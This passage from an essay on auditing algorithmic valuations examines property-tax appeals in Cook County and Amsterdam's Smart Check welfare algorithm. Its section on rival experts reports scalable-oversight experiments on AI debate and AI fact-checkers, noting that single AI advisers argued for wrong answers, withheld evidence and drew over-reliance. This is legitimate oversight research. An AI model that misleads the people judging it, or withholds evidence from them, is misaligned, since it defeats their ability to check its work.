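Myers and colleagues recommended changes in seventeen areas. They wanted the two offices to share data on rents and expenses, verify sales, run regular ratio studies and use a common method for handling property tax when valuing buildings from their income. The county's president, Toni Preckwinkle, said she planned annual ratio studies, according to The Real Deal's *Cook County study reveals systemic flaws in commercial property taxes, urges reform*.

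The tax recommendation has a large effect on values. An assessor can value an office block by dividing its yearly income by the rate of return that investors expect. Property tax reduces that income, but the tax depends on the value the assessor is trying to find. Assessors usually solve this by leaving the tax out of the expenses and adding the tax rate to the rate of return. A building that earns 100 a year before tax, with an expected return of 8% and a tax rate of 2%, is worth 100 divided by 0.10, or 1,000. If another assessor's office expects a tax rate of 3% but agrees on everything else, it will value the building at 909, which is 9% less.

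According to Yi's *Cook County Property Tax Reform Group Announces New, Unified Method*, officials turned the recommendations into more than 40 workstreams. For the 2026 revaluation of the south and west suburbs, both offices agreed to estimate tax rates from how rates changed after the previous revaluation. Civic Consulting Alliance helped give each project an owner, a timeline and a place on a steering committee's agenda, according to its *Commercial Property Tax Report Implementation*. Without this work, both offices can easily praise an audit and then not use it.

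There is some sign of an effect. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *North Suburban Homeowners See Slower Burden Shift in 2025 Reassessment* (2026) reports that the Board's decisions cut commercial value in the northern suburbs by 20% in 2022 and by 14% in 2025. The office says that greater agreement with the Board may be part of the reason. But the office is a party to the dispute, and a smaller cut shows only that the two offices' values are closer together, when both could be wrong. Another ratio study is needed to test whether the final values are closer to the market.

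### Which valuations to check

Ratio studies rely on properties that have sold, which may differ from the rest. The auditor of a planning system could instead investigate a random sample from the complete list of valuations.

If 1% of valuations are wrong, a committee that checks 299 randomly chosen cases has a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Each case has a 99% chance of being right, so the chance that all 299 are right is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. The sample size is much the same for ten thousand valuations as for ten million. Rarer errors need larger samples. If only one valuation in a thousand is wrong, the committee has to check about 3,000 for the same chance of seeing an error.

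The arithmetic assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only half, they need 598 cases for the same 95% chance. A committee can estimate its catch rate by planting known mistakes among the real cases. Reviewers can also miss a pattern in a random sample. Suppose rural clinics make up 5% of all cases, and the system misjudges a fifth of them and nothing else. The overall error rate is 1%, and a sample of 299 would contain about 15 rural clinics, three of them misjudged. Reviewers might easily put three errors down to chance. To learn about rural clinics, the committee would have to draw a separate sample of them.

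Most valuations checked at random turn out to be right, so an auditor may instead choose cases by the money at stake. If 100 valuations out of 10,000 account for half the budget, checking those 100 covers half the money with 1% of the work. This protects the budget well but does little to protect people with small claims. An auditor who checked only the more expensive of the two houses in the earlier example would conclude that the office undervalues property, while the owner of the cheaper one went on paying too much.

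Another method is to check the valuations that the model marks as most uncertain. Suppose it marks 500 of its 10,000 valuations this way, and 20% of those are wrong, compared with 1% of the other 9,500. Checking all 500 would find 100 errors, while a random sample of 500 would find about 10. But the targeted check would miss the 95 errors among the other valuations and give the committee no evidence that they existed.

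Confident errors are likely when the data is wrong. If the records list the clinic as needing 3 units of steel when it needs 2, the calculation still runs normally and the answer doesn't look doubtful. A committee that can check 500 valuations might choose 200 from the uncertain cases and 300 at random from the rest. It would expect to find about 40 errors in the first group and have a 95% chance of catching at least one confident error in the second. The committee should draw the random sample itself, because operators who choose the cases can steer the committee away from bad ones.

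### When there is no sale price

Sale prices can be scarce even for property. Hospitals are sold so rarely that IAAO allows auditors to leave them out of studies of an office's performance. In a fully planned economy the shortage would be general because, as Mises pointed out, nobody would trade machines and raw materials. Auditors would need other evidence, and each possible source tests only part of a valuation.

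Realised outcomes are the closest thing to a sale price. The city can use hospital records to test the plan's labour estimate for a bed, and it can also test a shadow price. According to the software, 3 more units of labour would let the city make 2 more beds and 1 fewer bus. The city could check this by hiring the extra labour, but it could not test the council's weights this way.

Outcomes also tend to arrive late, and they are missing for everything the system rejected. If the software rejects the clinic, nobody finds out how many patients it would have treated. An auditor who looks only at approved projects can discover that some were worse than predicted, but not that a rejected one would have been better. The city could learn about rejected projects by approving a few of them at random, though some would waste steel. A valuation can also help cause the outcome that seems to confirm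 it. If a low score leads to a patient getting less care, the patient may do badly for that reason, whatever the score was supposed to predict.

Auditors can check valuations immediately by comparing them with those from a separate model. Where sales are scarce, IAAO allows comparison with either independent appraisals or a separate model, provided someone has tested the model and the auditors clearly state that they used estimates instead of prices. For property, they can test the model on buildings that do sell, but this test might not be available in a planned economy.

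Agreement between two models proves little if they share the same data. A second program given the engineers' figures for beds and buses would also produce shadow prices of 2 and 1, even if a bed really took 3 units of labour. Disagreement is more informative, but it does not show which model is wrong, and the people who supply a rival valuation may have a stake in the answer. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *Sales Ratio Analysis of Appraisals in Commercial Appeals* compared 60 appraisals that owners had filed in appeals with the prices the properties later sold for. The median appraisal was 62% of the sale price. The Assessor has an interest in discrediting such appraisals, but the sales at least gave both sides evidence to argue from, without which a committee would have had no way to choose between two conflicting numbers.

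Auditors can also rerun the system with changed inputs. If they change only the name of the neighbourhood that wants the clinic, the valuation should stay the same. They can also find how wrong an estimate would have to be to change a decision. The software rejects the clinic when a bed takes 2 units of labour. Repeated runs would show that the rejection stands until the figure reaches 2.75, when the clinic's inputs are worth exactly 8 points. A small error in the engineers' estimate therefore wouldn't change the decision, and the committee should send someone to measure only if it suspects a large one.

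Re-runs can expose inconsistency and fragile decisions, but a consistent system can still be wrong. Software that valued every clinic at half its proper worth would pass the neighbourhood test. Someone also has to decide which inputs should matter. A neighbourhood's name should not affect a valuation, but its distance from the nearest hospital probably should, and the two are correlated in real data.

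### Auditing the process instead

When auditors cannot check the numbers, they can still examine how an office produces them. IAAO recommends this kind of performance review for business equipment and other movable property, whose sales are hard to trace. The review covers the office's staffing, valuation methods and efforts to find everything it should be taxing. Omissions matter because an audit of the listed items cannot detect them. If an office values listed equipment at 90% of its worth but has missed 5% of the equipment in the district, IAAO puts the true level at 85.5%. In a planning system, the equivalent would be patients who never got into the queue, so their claims have no valuation to check.

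*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach to studying Avola, a tool that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility in an unnamed Dutch city. Caseworkers use its output when they decide whether someone qualifies. The city's public register of algorithms lists the data Avola uses, the laws it applies and how to complain. The researchers asked eight people from city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups to map the system and its oversight, then used a method from safety engineering to look for ways control could fail.

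The group identified hazards that the register alone would not have revealed, including denial of benefits, a decline in the tool's performance and people's inability to contest wrong decisions. These are useful leads for a committee, and they suggest that publishing a description of a system is a weak substitute for investigating it. But the participants included no developers or welfare applicants, and the researchers identified what could go wrong without measuring how often it did.

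An auditor could count Avola's errors because the law provides an answer independent of the software. Lawyers could decide 299 randomly chosen applications without seeing the tool's output, and the auditor could compare their decisions with the tool's, allowing for cases on which the lawyers disagree. But no statute sets the value of a unit of steel, so an auditor of the city's plan would have to visit the hospitals and bus factories and measure what they use.

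## The information and expertise a committee needs

A committee can settle one number by measuring the steel in a building, but it also has to judge whether the model's developers included the right things. Its members will usually know far less about that than the developers do. Russell and Tremblay-Pepin argue that no form of oversight fully closes this gap. Their argument concerns the economists who would advise a democratically planned economy, and they have no data because no such economy exists. But the argument has distinct steps that a reader can test individually.

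### Why oversight cannot remove hidden bias

Every analysis leaves things out, so an economist has to choose what to count. A standard calculation of a firm's efficiency counts wages but not the housework that gets employees ready for work, or any harm the job does to their mental health. The economist must also choose how to count what is included. To add the cost of poor mental health to the cost of concrete, someone has to put both in a common unit by deciding how much of one equals how much of the other.

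Outsiders cannot check all these choices, because there are too many and each one leads to more. Turning a vote for environmental sustainability into numbers, for example, takes a series of them. A complete record would be very long, and Russell and Tremblay-Pepin doubt that non-specialists could learn from it how each choice affected the result. They call the outsiders' situation epistemic dependence, the philosopher John Hardwig's term for having to rely on expert work one cannot check.

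The people who make the choices can therefore hide a preference in them without any one choice looking suspicious. The city's software rejected the clinic because the clinic's inputs were worth 9 points and the council valued it at 8. Suppose an engineer who wants the clinic built raises the four estimates of the labour and steel needed for beds and buses by 6% and lowers the two estimates for the clinic by 6%. The clinic's inputs are now worth 7.98 points, so the software accepts it. No single change would have brought the figure below 8.6, and a 6% error in an engineering estimate would surprise few people.

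Russell and Tremblay-Pepin expect stricter disclosure rules to help only partly, because someone who knows the rules can design the next manipulation to comply with them. Very skilled overseers might find a hidden manipulation, but the search would take so much time that there would be little point in consulting experts. They conclude that oversight reduces covert favouritism but cannot end it.

That conclusion is modest, since few kinds of oversight eliminate the problem they are meant to prevent. A committee needs to know how much favouritism it would miss, and the argument gives no way to estimate this. The argument is most convincing about the choice of what to count, because a reviewer can question a number in the model but may never think of one that is missing.

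### From economists to software

The argument is weaker for software in one respect, because a committee can itself re-run the software with different assumptions. An economist could do the same with an analysis, but the committee would have to trust the economist to do it properly. Russell and Tremblay-Pepin object that nobody can say how many scenarios would be enough. If each of the city's six estimates might be too high, too low or about right, there are 729 combinations to try, and with 20 estimates there are about 3.5 billion.

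However, software can search for a combination of errors that would reverse the decision. The committee could ask for the smallest percentage error that, applied to all six estimates at once, would get the clinic accepted, which is 5.9%. If engineers' estimates are often wrong by 10%, ordinary errors could reverse the rejection. An auditor who changed only the estimate of the labour in a bed would have thought this much less likely, because that estimate alone would have to be wrong by more than a third. But re-running the model won't reveal a factor that it leaves out.

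Software also makes the problem worse in one respect. Russell and Tremblay-Pepin's pirate at least knows where the treasure is, and a committee can question an economist or find out who pays them. But a model trained on past decisions may contain a bias that nobody put there, so there may be nobody who knows why it produced a particular number. The committee can't simply rely on the model's explanation either, because that explanation may not describe what produced the number.

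The "explainable" models that builders sometimes offer as a solution would usually not give a committee of ordinary citizens the explanation it needs. Tessa Cramwinckel studied such models for the Dutch statistics office, CBS, and found that in most cases "explainable" means scientists can explain the algorithm to each other, but not to an ordinary citizen (*Research into fair and explainable algorithms*).

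### Knowledge that never reaches the committee

Another problem is that the people who know what matters, like Hayek's "man on the spot", may be far from the committee. Martinelli explains this with Hayek's distinction between economic data, such as incomes and credit scores, and economic knowledge, which belongs to particular people in particular circumstances. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't put it into words. In Martinelli's example, a planner may know how much money Sarah has and that she needs a car to get to work, but not that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount.

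Affected people can tell the committee what the records leave out. Sarah, for example, knows about her uncle and could mention him. Testimony works less well for tacit knowledge, or for facts that change before the next meeting. And since no committee could hear everyone affected by a national plan, testimony is more useful for finding out what a model omits than for correcting valuations one by one.

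### Amsterdam's Participation Council

Amsterdam presented its Smart Check algorithm to the city's Participation Council, which advised officials on welfare and had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates. Smart Check scored welfare applications by how likely they were to need investigation, but it didn't set anyone's benefit. An investigator could demand bank records or visit an applicant's home unannounced. More than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

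The city chose a type of model that people can inspect, and the final version used 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. In late 2021 the project team gave the Participation Council an in-depth presentation, described on the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam. The presentation covered the algorithm's purpose, data and parameters, an analysis of its bias, and how it would change caseworkers' jobs. Members asked questions and deliberated before giving formal advice.

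In March 2022 the Participation Council advised the city to stop the project. Members thought using age as a risk factor for fraud was discriminatory. They considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected to the city using algorithms on its residents' data without transparency or democratic control. The team removed age and some other variables, then continued.

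Two months later, the city's analysts tested the model on recent applications and found that it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The Participation Council had seen a bias analysis, but it had to give its advice before this evidence existed. In an interview in Cursor, *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts says that people can only really determine discrimination after it has occurred. If she is right, a committee that reviews a system only before its launch will miss much of what it needs to know.

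The verdict on bias also depended on how one counted. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom, gives these figures for the first model:

| Applicants wrongly flagged | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| As a share of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| As a share of those flagged in the group | 39.60% | 33.33% |

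The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the measure in the top row, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the measure below it, because flags against them were more often mistaken. The city chose the top measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Russell and Tremblay-Pepin expect experts to hide this kind of choice in technical detail, but a small table is enough to explain it. Benefit recipients could have made the choice as well as any statistician, and they knew more about what an investigation was like. Elisabeth IJmker, an elected city councillor, said the city had yet to settle as a matter of policy what it meant by bias.

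The analysts then adjusted the training data until Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags. In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports attributed the large number of wrongful flags to a threshold that was probably too low, but had no simple explanation for the reversal. The model's builders did not foresee the reversal, even though the model was inspectable and had 15 inputs.

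The city and Lighthouse Reports disagree about how well the pilot worked. In its summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the city claims that Smart Check appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that one was warranted barely changed. Lighthouse Reports' account deserves more weight because the organization published its data, while the city's summary gives no figures.

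Both accounts link the end of the project to bias. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped Smart Check in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. Earlier that month, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher advising the city, had also recommended ending it. The elected city council agreed with the alderman the following April. The Participation Council had asked for the project to end twenty months before he acted. In its account, the city calls citizen participation crucial. The Participation Council's advice did change some of the model's inputs, but the alderman's reason for stopping the project came from the pilot.

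Ending the pilot returned applicants to a process that the city had also found to be biased. When the city tested its caseworkers as a benchmark for the software, they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Anke van der Vliet, a Participation Council member who had helped found a group for women on welfare in the 1970s, told reporters that council members had always said the old process was discriminatory. If so, they knew something that officials learned only by building an algorithm, which is the strongest support this case offers for the reply to Hayek.

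Amsterdam discontinued the Participation Council in 2024. Its successor has at most twelve seats, and Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025) reserves at least six of them for benefit clients or their representatives.

### Access to data, code and logs

Lighthouse Reports could check the city's claims because officials released the code and documents in response to its public records request. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and gave them totals for each group. The totals showed that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and that the adjustment for nationality had made this worse. A city spokesperson later said that the city's own bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

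A committee could use the same arrangement, but like the journalists, it would have to trust the operator to run the tests honestly. The city also couldn't reproduce its original split between training and test data. A committee should therefore have its own staff run the tests where the law allows, and require the operator to save the exact data, code and settings behind every valuation.

Published descriptions missed the hazards in Avola, and they can also be out of date. The official entry for Smart Check, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists the algorithm as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate, and fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The text evidently dates from before the pilot, so someone who relied on it would not learn why the city abandoned the algorithm.

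### Technical staff and rival experts

A committee needs someone to write the tests, which is a good reason to have permanent technical staff. Russell and Tremblay-Pepin point out that learning to spot buried judgments takes about as long as becoming an economist. Training every member is therefore impractical, but the committee could hire people who already have the skills. It would then depend on its staff instead of the system's builders, which is an improvement if the staff answer to the committee and aren't hoping the builders will hire them next.

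The evidence on how well such staff would do is indirect. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three economists or social scientists with PhD-level training checked 280 outputs of AI-assisted research for critical defects. Their average agreement was 0.67, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two reviewers would agree half the time by chance, that score means they agreed on about five cases in six, so a committee would want more than one expert opinion on an important valuation. Better tools may also help. In a controlled study, participants found more faulty AI-written explanations with *ExCritique* (2026), a visual tool for examining them, than with a simpler tool.

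Russell and Tremblay-Pepin doubt that rival economists would solve the problem. The winner of a debate may just be better at hiding flaws, and economists with the same training may share a blind spot. They still want experts with genuinely different views to argue openly, as long as none claims to be neutral.

Experiments with AI advocates give some idea of what rivalry adds. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that most of the public knows little about. In the debates, two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements, one true and one false, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the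 debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that was not statistically significant.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9% among judges with mainstream views. One reason may be that a lone adviser can withhold the important evidence, while a rival has a reason to bring it up. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in an earlier experiment to withheld evidence.

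These results favour two advocates over one, but 57.6% is not much better than random guessing. Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions, although that gain, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily have been due to chance. A committee also could not safely leave the judging to a weaker AI. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Debate may also help less as systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which debate did best of the methods tested, but all of them succeeded less often as the system under review grew stronger.

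A single adviser in these experiments typically argued for the wrong answer half the time. A planning system would need to be right far more often for anyone to use it, and its rarer errors would be easier to miss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people checking an AI they knew was usually but not always right, and concludes that giving them meaningful help is difficult.

How a group reaches its decision also matters. Carro and colleagues ran experiments with both people and AI models as judges. Their best result with people, a rise from 45.8% to 65.3%, came from a vote that gave some judges more weight than others. Deliberation was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, a minority that started out right gave way more often than one that started out wrong, even when the correct minority was more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

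Advocates can also help the committee by narrowing their disagreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems jointly reduce a complex dispute to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. Two advocates who disagreed about the clinic might find that their dispute depended on whether a bed takes more than 2.75 units of labour. The committee could then send someone to a hospital to find out, rather than decide who argued better.

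### AI assistants for reviewers

An AI assistant can also help reviewers without arguing for a side. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) compared people with an AI fact-checker on 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence, a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the people could also see evidence the AI had found.

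Search results and quoted evidence helped people when the AI was right and did not mislead them when it was wrong. When the assistant also displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. As people got better at the task, even the evidence alone stopped helping, and the assistance that had pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. Members of a permanent committee would get plenty of practice, so the committee would have to keep checking whether its assistant was still useful. It would also still need random samples to find errors the system made with high confidence.

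Giving all members the same AI critique may also make their opinions more alike. In a very small study reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers rated a research paper from the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. These eight ratings don't show which group judged the paper better, but a committee that wants independent opinions should have its members write down their own before reading the critique.

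## Appeals: who challenges a valuation and who pays when they win

People affected by a valuation often know things about it that a committee's staff would never think to check, and an appeal lets them use that knowledge. But a plan's resources are limited, so when an appeal succeeds, someone else usually gets less.

Suppose the sponsors of three clinics appeal to the city, and each group proves that its clinic needs 3 units of labour and 2 of steel. Those inputs are worth 8 points at the shadow prices, which is the value the council gives a clinic, so the city builds all three. That leaves 91 units of labour and 74 of steel, enough for 36 beds and 19 buses instead of 40 and 20. By the city's own weights nothing is lost, since the plan still totals 280 points. But the patients who would have used the other four beds were not at the hearing and may never learn that it took place.

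### Ten houses and a fixed levy

Property tax makes this kind of transfer easy to see, because a local government typically decides how much to raise and then divides the total in proportion to assessed values. Suppose ten identical houses share a levy of $100,000. Each is worth 100, but the tax office has assessed each at 120. The error harms no one because it is the same for every house, so each owner still pays $10,000.

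Four owners then appeal, and the appeal board correctly cuts their assessments to 100. The total assessed value is now 4 × 100 plus 6 × 120, or 1,120. Each of the four pays 100/1,120 of the levy, which is $8,929, and each of the other six pays 120/1,120, which is $10,714. The board's correct decisions have made the levy less fair, because owners of identical houses now pay different amounts.

| Owners who appeal | Bill for each owner who appealed | Bill for each owner who did not |
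|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $10,000 |
| 1 | $8,475 | $10,169 |
| 4 | $8,929 | $10,714 |
| 9 | $9,804 | $11,765 |
| 10 | $10,000 | – |

The first owner to appeal saves $1,525 and the last saves $1,765, so owners have more reason to appeal as more of their neighbours do. But if all ten appeal, they save nothing compared with nobody appealing, and they lose the time and money they spent on it.

After four appeals, the average error across the houses would have fallen from 20 to 12, but the coefficient of dispersion would have risen from 0 to 6.7. Tax bills depend on how evenly an office values property, so the owners were better off when the errors were larger but equal. The board could have avoided the problem by looking beyond the individual appeal and cutting all ten assessments once the first appeal revealed the common error.

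Appeals work better when the errors differ from house to house. Suppose the office assesses five of the houses at 120 and the other five at 80, so the owners pay $12,000 and $8,000. If the owners of the five overvalued houses appeal and win, they pay $11,111 and the others pay $8,889, both closer to the $10,000 that each should pay. The owners of the undervalued houses have no reason to appeal, so appeals correct only half of the errors and lower the average assessment from 100 to 90. If a committee relied on appeals alone, its valuations would therefore drift in the appellants' favour.

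### Cook County's Board of Review

In Cook County, owners can appeal to the Assessor and then to the Board of Review, which has three elected commissioners. Owners who are still dissatisfied can go to a state body and finally to court, according to WTTW News' *Appeals Filed by Cook County Businesses Added $2B to Homeowners’ Property Tax*. The Assessor's office values homes with a statistical model based on sales, while its analysts value commercial buildings, mostly by estimating their income. Only the home valuations are automated, but owners of both kinds of property split the same total tax bill.

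In *A Broken Property Tax Appeals System*, the county's elected Treasurer, Maria Pappas (2025), compared every owner's tax after appeals with an estimate of what it would have been without them. Businesses won about $25.5 billion in reductions to their valuations from 2021 to 2023, while homeowners won $2.8 billion. Appeals saved businesses about $3.3 billion in tax, or 12.5% of their total, and raised homeowners' tax by $1.9 billion, or 6.9%. The other $1.4 billion would have gone to special taxing districts but was never billed.

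The gap had widened, partly because the Assessor had significantly raised his initial valuations of business property, which gave owners more to appeal. Between 2015 and 2017, businesses won reductions of $9.9 billion and homeowners $3.2 billion, according to *Treasurer's office study finds business appeals shift tax bill burden* (McDevitt, 2025). The Board granted more than two-thirds of the business reductions, and the rest came through the Assessor's own appeals process.

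Businesses appealed 64% of the time and homeowners 27%. Among homeowners, the rate depended heavily on income:

| Household income in the area | Homeowners who appealed |
|---|---|
| under $50,000 | 11% |
| $50,000 to $74,999 | 19% |
| $75,000 to $99,999 | 25% |
| $100,000 to $149,999 | 35% |
| $150,000 or more | 46% |

Homeowners in mostly white neighbourhoods appealed about 36% of the time, compared with 14% in Latino neighbourhoods and 11% in Black ones. Together, the appeals raised taxes by 5.2% in the richest areas and almost 9.8% in the poorest, or about $260 and $490 on a $5,000 bill. As a group, even the homeowners who appealed most often were worse off than if nobody had appealed, because businesses' reductions outweighed their own.

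Pappas's study suggests that poorer homeowners may have less time to appeal, doubt that they have the clout to win, or be unable to afford a lawyer. But McDevitt notes that the study found no significant correlation between hiring a lawyer or tax representative and winning. If that finding holds, the cost of unnecessary help is deterring some homeowners, and telling them they don't need it would be much cheaper than providing lawyers.

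Other obstacles are more practical. Impact for Equity's *Appealing to Reason* (2026) reports that most of the application materials are only in English and that the online system doesn't work well on phones. It also reports that homeowners of colour are less likely to win when they appeal, and get smaller reductions when they win. Equal appeal rates would therefore narrow the gap but not close it.

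More appeals would also add to an already enormous caseload. The Board processed over 273,000 appeals for the 2024 tax year and over 290,000 for 2025, even though the county's assessments had become more accurate. Impact for Equity attributes the growth partly to sharp increases in tax bills, and notes that some owners routinely appeal every year. The example of the ten houses shows why appealing every year can make sense even when an office treats everyone alike.

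In practice, analysts review the appeals. If the three commissioners reviewed 290,000 appeals together, at one minute each, they would need about 4,800 hours, or more than two working years. Impact for Equity found it unclear whether the analysts follow a standard method, especially at the Board, which makes it hard for owners to know what evidence would help them.

### Whether the Board corrects errors or creates them

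The Treasurer's study shows who paid more because of appeals, but not who should have. The Board tells its critics that commercial property was over-assessed to begin with. Larry Rogers Jr., a Board commissioner, blamed the methods of the Assessor, Fritz Kaegi, and called him the worst assessor he had seen (Schulte, 2025, *Cook County assessor, Board of Review blame each other*). Kaegi said that in the 2024 reassessment of Chicago the Board cut home values by 1% and commercial values by 17%, which cost each homeowner $700.

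Kaegi's percentages are consistent with either explanation. Suppose a town has ten houses assessed at 100 each and an office block assessed at 1,000, and it needs to raise $100,000 in property tax. Each homeowner pays $5,000. If an appeal board cuts the houses' assessments by 1% and the office block's by 17%, each homeowner's bill rises 8.8% to $5,440, even though every homeowner won an appeal.

If the office block is worth 1,000, the homeowners are now paying some of its tax. But if it is worth 830, each house should have been paying $5,464 all along, and the appeals have brought the bills almost exactly to the correct amounts. To tell which is true, someone has to find out what the office block is worth, which can't be determined from the size of the cuts or the amount of tax that moved.

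The county's 2024 study of commercial valuations partly supported each side, finding that the Board's cuts brought values close to the market in Chicago but left them too low in the suburbs. Chicago is the largest of the three areas that the county reassesses in turn, so a substantial part of the $25.5 billion may have been justified. The Treasurer's study did not separate the justified reductions from the rest, so its $1.9 billion is an estimate of how much tax shifted to homeowners, whether or not the shift was justified. It is an upper bound on the unjustified shift only if none of the homeowners' own reductions were deserved.

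In Chicago, at least, the amount that moved wrongly was probably much smaller than the amount that moved.

University of Chicago research also supports both sides. According to the Cook County Assessor's Office's *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms* (2025), the research found that home values had become much fairer under Kaegi and that commercial appeals to the Board shifted 3 to 4% of the tax base onto homes every year. WTTW News' *Two-Term Incumbent Fritz Kaegi Concedes to Pat Hynes* reports that the research also found Kaegi had at first assessed Chicago's commercial property too high in 2021, a finding the office left out of its announcement. The Assessor is a party to this dispute, so his office's summaries need the same checking as any other party's.

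If Kaegi's figures for 2024 are right, the Board left the software's valuations almost unchanged and cut the analysts' valuations heavily. The model may have been more accurate, but commercial owners also have more money at stake, and their valuations depend on assumptions that are easier to dispute. In the earlier example of an office block worth 1,000, an owner who persuades the Board that investors expect a return of 10% instead of 8% cuts the value by 17%, to 833, without disputing any fact about the building. A homeowner has no comparable assumption to dispute, because the model bases its estimate on what other houses sold for.

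A planning system would have both kinds of valuation. Its shadow prices would rest on estimates that a well-funded appellant could dispute one by one, as the clinic's sponsors did with their steel. The committee should expect most of the large reductions to go to appellants who can afford such challenges, whether or not their valuations are the least accurate.

### The dispute in 2026

In most appeals, the Board hears only the owner's side, because the Assessor's staff can attend just a small fraction of the hearings. Kaegi created a team to argue for his valuations of large commercial properties, and the team defended 14 of them, mostly of data centres, in the 2025 appeals. *Assessor's Office Defends Higher Data Center Assessments at Appeal Hearings* (Cook County Assessor's Office, 2026) reports that four of the properties, whose owners had asked for cuts of between 24% and 90%, got no reduction,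 and another four got reductions of less than 25%. These results are encouraging, and they fit the experiments in which judges did better with two advocates than with one. But the office chose the cases itself, and nobody knows what the Board would have decided if the office's staff had not attended.

The data centre company Digital Realty avoided hearings on three other properties by settling with local school districts, which agreed to cuts of about 29%, 34% and 68%. The Board has to accept such a settlement before it takes effect, but the Board, the Assessor and the homeowners who may have to make up the difference take no part in the negotiations. A planning committee that let appellants settle privately with one of the affected agencies would have the same problem.

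In the northern suburbs, homes' share of the tax base rose from 66% before the 2025 reassessment to 68% after the appeals, according to the Cook County Assessor's Office. In 2022 the shift was twice as large, from 63% to 67%. These figures cover the whole reassessment, so they reflect ordinary changes in the market as well as appeals. The Cook County Treasurer's Office's *Property Taxes Up $743.8 Million; Homeowners Hit Again* (2026) attributes the 2025 shift to home values rising faster than business values. Homeowners' bills can therefore rise even if the Board decides every appeal correctly.

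Voters had to decide whom to blame for their bills without a clear answer to this question. Kaegi blamed the Board, but he lost the Democratic primary in March 2026 to Pat Hynes, a former employee, by 47.5% to 52.5%, according to CBS News' *Pat Hynes defeats Fritz Kaegi in Democratic primary for Cook County assessor*. The Real Deal (2026) reported that the property industry had also seemed ready for a change. Hynes won the general election in November after promising stability and a "detente" with the Board, according to Quig (2026), in *Cook County assessor favorite Patrick Hynes vows ‘stability,’ detente with appeals board*.

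Hynes doubts that falling office values have hurt homeowners as much as people think. In WTTW News' *Pat Hynes on Winning Cook County Assessor Race, Easing Tax Burdens* (2026), he says that two-thirds of Chicago's central business district is in tax increment financing districts, where the tax on any growth in value goes into a development fund. When values there fall, the fund may collect less, and other owners do not have to make up the whole loss. The Treasurer's study partly supports him, since $1.4 billion of the businesses' savings came at the expense of special taxing districts, but homeowners paid the other $1.9 billion.

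Once the Assessor finishes the current reassessment, his next big task is to revalue Chicago. Better relations between his office and the Board might mean that they keep working towards common methods, which would help owners predict their bills. They might also mean that his staff stop contesting appeals, so that the Board again hears from only one side.

### Denials that nobody appeals

An appeals process can also fail because too few people use it. In the United States, many older people get their public health coverage through private insurers under Medicare Advantage. The insurers require advance approval for many treatments and refuse more than 3 million requests a year. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found in its analyses of 2023 and 2024 that patients and their doctors appealed only about 12% of these denials. More than 80% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

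Patients appeal about 12 of every 100 denials and win about 10 of those appeals. That success rate of more than 80% can't be applied to all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The other 88 denials are untested, so the insurers' overall error rate could be anywhere from about 10%, if all 88 were correct, to about 98%, if none were. Some reversals also happen because a doctor sends in a document that was missing from the original request, so the insurer's first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence it had.

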